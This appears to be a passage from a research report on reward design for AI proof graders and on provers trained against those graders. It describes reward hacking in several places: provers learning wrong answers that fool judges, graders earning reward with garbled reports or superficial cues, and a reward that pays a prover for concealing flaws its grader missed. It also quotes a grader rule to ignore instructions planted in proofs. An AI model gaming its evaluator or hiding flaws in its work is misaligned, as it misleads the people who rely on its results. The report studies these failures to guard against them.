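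The automatic labelling procedure applies the exhibit-a-flaw rule to the training data. If the grader misses a flaw in every reading, the procedure labels the proof correct and uses it in the next round of training, which can reinforce the grader's tendency to miss such flaws. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no separate figure for flawed proofs that the procedure labelled correct.

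### Matching the expert's error

Kong and colleagues trained the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a grader in July 2026, using the four-level VerifierBench scale described earlier as the reward. On a flawed proof, the grader earns 1 or 0.75 if it finds the fatal error, depending on the rest of its report. It earns 0.5 if it rejects the proof for an entirely wrong reason and 0 if it accepts the proof.

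They also trained a version with a reward for the verdict alone, so their experiment is the most direct test of an error-finding reward. The table shows their results on 94 held-out proofs, converted to error rates. Each of the last four rows adds one change to the row above it.

| Grader (July 2026) | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 24% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 33% | 35% |
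| Reward for the reasons too | 28% | 34% |
| More expert-marked, mostly flawed proofs | 20% | 43% |
| Added correct proofs | 23% | 19% |
| All eight readings must accept | 15% | 21% |

Rewarding the reasons lowered false acceptance by about 5 percentage points without raising false rejection, but the evidence is thin. If roughly half of the 94 proofs are flawed, as in VerifierBench, the difference is about two proofs.

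The choice of training data had a larger effect. Adding annotations of difficult proofs made the grader harsher because most of those proofs were flawed. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by strong models to the training data as correct examples. False rejection fell by more than half, and false acceptance rose only slightly.

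### Labelling every step

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues (October 2026) use Lean instead of human notes to label the steps. A Claude model writes a proof and pairs each sentence with a line of Lean code, without seeing whether the code works. Lean checks the lines in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. Another model call filters out failures it attributes to the code rather than the mathematics. The dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps. The grader trained on it reads only the ordinary sentences.

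The reward is 0.7 times a step score plus 0.3 times a verdict score, which is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct times the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a correct proof, the step score is 1 if the grader labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

In this example, a ten-step proof has its first error in step 8, so seven steps are correct and three are incorrect. The last column shows what the reward would be if the step score were the share of steps with the right label.

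| Grader's labels | Recall, correct steps | Recall, incorrect steps | Reward | Reward with simple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| All incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Incorrect from step 6 | 5/7 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Incorrect from step 9 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Incorrect from step 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A product is 0 if either factor is 0, so a grader that gives every step the same label earns no step score. With the simple share, it could accept this flawed proof outright and still earn almost half the full reward. Giving every step the same label earns a step score only when the first step is wrong. There are then no correct steps, so their recall counts as 1, and labelling every step incorrect is right.

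The product discourages guessing much less. Suppose a grader detects that a ten-step proof is flawed but cannot locate the error, which is equally likely to be in any step. Its expected reward is about 0.79 if it labels every step from step 6 onwards incorrect. The reward therefore depends mostly on detecting a flaw and roughly locating it, and the grader's reasons do not affect it.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with this reward for 500 updates, once on the Lean labels and once on PRM800K's human labels. The grader trained on Lean labels had a higher balanced accuracy for whole solutions on Hard2Verify (72.8%, compared with 63.1% for the grader trained on PRM800K) and on IMO-GradingBench (66.4%, compared with 57.0%). The grader trained on PRM800K was better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Because both graders were trained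 with the same reward, these results compare the two sets of labels and don't show whether a step-level reward is better than a verdict-only one.

The untrained model's balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify was 37.1%, below the 50% a grader would get by accepting everything, because the benchmark counted malformed answers as wrong. Part of the improvement from training therefore came from learning the output format. Training the same model to solve problems raised its accuracy on final answers from 30.0% to 47.5% but lowered its grading scores on all four outside benchmarks.

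The better of the two graders would still be a weak source of rewards. When it picked one of 16 proofs for each IMO-GradingBench problem, its pick was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

### Errors in the Lean labels

Lean can reject a line of code even when the sentence beside it is sound. Claude Opus 5 checked 47 proofs that the procedure had labelled flawed and found no error in 20. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the error types that seemed to come mainly from the code. In each of the two largest remaining types, Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 sampled steps correct and justified.

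One of the paper's printed examples appears to have this problem. The task is to find, among 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, four whose product is a fourth power. Each number has one of 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is an induction argument that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The dataset labels this step as the first error.

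But the written argument is sound. Whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so one can remove that pair and repeat. The gap is in step 6, which assumes that the pairs' products all have different square roots. They may not, since 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 both equal 4². Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark marked both wrong. A grader from a longer training run flagged step 5 and received full credit.

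Training on such labels could make a grader object too early. At three successive checkpoints of that longer run, the grader flagged a step before the human-marked error in 158, then 236, then 379 ProcessBench solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that it was flagging true but unjustified steps, which ProcessBench usually doesn't count as errors. Some of these early flags may also be false alarms, but nobody has checked them yet.

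### What each reward encourages

The first error in the bounded-sequence proof from the start of this report is in step 3. The next table applies four rewards to that proof, assuming that the models comparing or rating the reports make no mistakes.

| Grader's report | Verdict only | Shao and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags step 3 for the right reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
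| Flags step 3 for a wrong reason | 1 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flags step 2 and everything after it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These differences matter when a grader suspects a flaw but can't find it. Suppose the proof is flawed with probability p and, for simplicity, that experts give every flawed proof a 0. Accepting the proof then earns 1 − p on average. Rejecting it with an invented error earns p if only the verdict counts, so rejecting is better when p is above 1/2. With the half credit from Kong and colleagues, rejecting this way earns p/2 and is better only when p is above 2/3. With the product from Shao and colleagues, it earns nothing and is never better.

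Penalising invented errors can therefore push a grader towards accepting a proof when it suspects an error but can't identify one, which is a problem if false acceptance is the main concern. In the ablation by Kong and colleagues, false acceptance fell instead, so better error-finding seems to have outweighed this incentive. A grader can also reject a suspect proof by identifying an unsupported claim, because all three error-finding schemes can treat a missing justification as an error. Justification gaps are therefore an important part of the training labels.

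### Training on the verdict alone

In 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 3,000 human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding only correct verdicts. On their set of 204 mostly flawed competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, but the share of correct proofs that the grader rejected also rose, from almost none to 5%.

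Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the grader on the solutions to 19 numerical problems described earlier. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer was 60.4% before training and 62.6% afterwards, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They suggest that the grader had become better calibrated and had learned to recognise signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at the mathematics.

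A comparison with the untrained model under the strict olympiad prompt supports this reading. The rates below come from the published precision and recall, and the first two columns use the 429 proofs discussed earlier.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | False acceptance, proofs | False rejection, proofs | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof prompt, untrained | 40% | 9% | 67% | 44% |
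| Whole-proof prompt, trained | 7% | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 5% | 44% | 16% | 8% |

After training, the grader performed similarly to the untrained grader with the strict prompt, although it rejected fewer correct proofs. Much of the improvement probably came from a change in strictness that a different prompt could have produced without training.

The training data also contain shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that labels a proof correct if the text contains a row of three dashes and the problem doesn't mention a triangle, and incorrect otherwise. It was right on 65% of the corpus's test proofs, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs tended to fail at geometry, and the better ones often separated sections with dashes. A grader can earn a verdict-only reward by learning such cues, but not full credit for locating errors,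 because neither cue identifies a step.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more abrupt failure. Their graders also earned a reward only for the verdict, and a random verdict is right half the time. Reports full of loops, repeated phrases or unexplained conclusions therefore often received full reward. In the collapses they inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 updates of the first such reports. Yang and colleagues added a second model that cancels the reward for garbled reports but doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent report of an imaginary error still passes.

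Yang and colleagues also found a bias towards acceptance early in training. A report that accepts a proof is usually much shorter than one that explains a flaw. The original form of group relative policy optimization gives every report the same total weight, so each word of a short report gets more weight. If an acceptance has 300 words and a rejection has 1,500, each word of the acceptance counts five times as much. Giving every word equal weight instead made the reports long and repetitive, so they used a mixture of the two weightings.

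With these corrections and about 21,000 training proofs, their largest grader's accuracy on 238 human-marked proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. Training on verdicts can therefore improve a grader even if it doesn't directly reward finding the real error.

### Provers trained against error-finding graders

The prover in DeepSeekMath-V2 writes a proof and then assesses it in the grader's format. In the prover's reward, Shao and colleagues weight the grader's score for the proof at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24. The self-assessment term is the product of two factors: how closely the prover's own score matches the grader's, and the meta-verifier's rating of the issues the prover lists.

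If the grader gives a proof 0, the prover gets 0.24 for accurately admitting the flaw and nothing for calling the proof perfect. The prover gets 1 for a correct proof that it recognises as correct. This encourages honesty as long as the grader is right. But if the grader misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, the prover gets 0.76 for admitting the flaw and up to 1 for calling the proof perfect, which rewards both the flawed proof and the failure to report the flaw.

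Mathematicians judged the final system's best proofs for three competitions and found complete solutions to 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. A prover that had learned only to get high scores from its grader would not have solved this many. When the system failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real issues in its own proof.

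For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Because the checked proofs were selected and revised in this way, the checks don't show how many ordinary training proofs earned a reward despite a flaw. Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts by their prover with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they used their own grader to score them, and it could have missed the same flaws it missed in training. They don't report training a second prover without meta-verification, so these results don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

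The other example uses a grader that must name the first error. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B in October to consult mathematics textbooks while writing proofs. Several of the researchers also worked on AdvancedMathBench. The team took 5,183 exercises from 158 textbooks and removed the solutions from the text the prover could read.

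The grader was GLM-5.2, which received a reference solution. A program split each proof into numbered steps at its blank lines, and the grader had to list the errors and give the index of the earliest error or unjustified leap. Its prompt was unusually explicit about vagueness. The grader had to treat a cited theorem as an unjustified leap if the proof didn't state the theorem's conditions or show that they held, and to ignore instructions hidden in a proof, such as "assume missing details are standard". These rules suggest the researchers had seen such proofs or expected them, but the paper doesn't report how common they were.

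Each proof went through eight reviews and earned a reward of 1 if none reported an error and −1 otherwise. The index of the first error did not affect the reward, so naming that error could help only by changing the grader's verdict. A separate reward for individual rounds of work depended on whether each textbook lookup was useful, not on whether each proof step was valid.

The prover's score rose from 51.5% to 79.5%. When the reward depended only on the grader's verdict, without the extra incentives to use the textbook, the score reached 74.9%. However, GLM-5.2 supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, and the paper reports no expert audit of its verdicts. Some of the increase could come from proofs that exploit the grader's mistakes.

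Indirect evidence suggests that the gain is at least partly real. The trained prover scored 79.8% when Kong and colleagues removed nine unrelated sections from each textbook, but 74.6% when they removed the section containing the exercise and the neighbouring sections. If the prover relied only on persuasive wording, it would not have scored lower without the relevant sections. The comparison does not show how many of the accepted proofs have gaps.

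The study also shows that training can change behavior that the reward doesn't measure. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the share of attempts in which the prover consulted the textbook fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, even as its score rose. Clarity could decline unnoticed in the same way. The prover is instructed to write one checkable step per paragraph, but it chooses where to break paragraphs, and the study doesn't report whether its steps grew longer.

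### What provers learn from a simple judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how often a judge accepted wrong work as training went on, which these proof-writing studies did not. The provers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solving grade-school problems. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and gave a one-word verdict on whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes".

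Wang tested twelve pairings of prover and judge. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in several pairings it collapsed. The table shows four of the pairings. To calculate the last column, Wang fixed a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, then measured how many wrong answers passed it before and late in training.

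| Prover and judge (October 2026) | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B prover, Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5B prover, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B prover, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B prover, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

When Wang rewarded the 1.5B prover for correct answers rather than for answers the judges accepted, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so it had failed to improve under the judges because of their verdicts. The 0.5B prover showed no clear gain even with the correct reward. Judges that initially separated right from wrong answers better tended to be fooled less, but the 7B judge still ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

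The accepted wrong answers were ordinary, fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. One was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. Among 120 such answers from runs with three of the judges, about a quarter contained an arithmetic error.

A judge that had to check each line would probably catch the error in 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. A wrong setup is harder to catch because every later line can follow correctly from it, so the judge must compare the first equation with the problem. Wang did not test a step-level judge, so the study shows only that localization should expose some of the exploits.

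Wang's figures probably don't carry over to proof grading, because the judges were small and answered without reasoning, while current proof graders write long analyses and sometimes see a reference solution. But the mechanism does carry over. Training favoured the errors that the judge missed, so the false acceptance rate measured before training was a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Those errors may be different in proofs. Nearly half of the flawed VerifierBench proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained an unjustified leap, so a prover trained against GPT-5.5 might learn to make such leaps instead of the false sums that Wang's provers learned to make.

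Training the grader may not stop provers from exploiting it. Wang cites a 2026 study by Yuzhen Huang and others that found provers could still exploit more accurate model-based checkers of mathematical answers, especially after the checkers were fine-tuned.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare provers trained against holistic and localizing graders while keeping everything else the same. None appears to track vagueness, step length or the number of gaps in a prover's proofs during training. The wrong answers accepted in Wang's study show no sign of a drift towards vagueness. They contained definite errors and, in one pairing, were about as long as the other answers (186 and 183 tokens on average). But short arithmetic solutions leave little room for vagueness.

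A proper test would train several copies of one prover on the same theorems and grade every proof with the same model and the same number of tokens. One copy would receive a holistic verdict, another a verdict from a grader that must quote the first error, and a third a verdict based on separate judgements of each step. A fourth would receive holistic verdicts made equally strict by unanimous voting. The comparisons of verdict formats also lacked this control.

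At several points in training, experts would mark a random sample of each prover's accepted proofs without knowing which grader the prover had. They would record false statements and justification gaps separately, because a localizing grader could reduce one and increase the other. A program could track the length of each step, phrases such as "clearly" and "by a standard argument", and citations that omit a theorem's conditions. A separate program should divide the proofs into steps, so that the prover can't gain by merging paragraphs.

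The main obstacle is the time experts need to mark proofs. To distinguish a prover with flaws in 10% of its accepted proofs from one with flaws in 20%, experts would need to mark about 200 accepted proofs from each, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Marking 200 responses for Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours. At that rate, marking proofs from four provers at two points in training would take over 4,000 hours, and repeating the training runs to rule out chance would take more.

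A cheaper first step would be to repeat Wang's experiment with a judge that must quote the first wrong line. The problems have known answers, so a program could measure false acceptance throughout training without expert marking. This would show whether localization slows the growth of false acceptance on simple problems, but it would provide little evidence about gaps in proofs.
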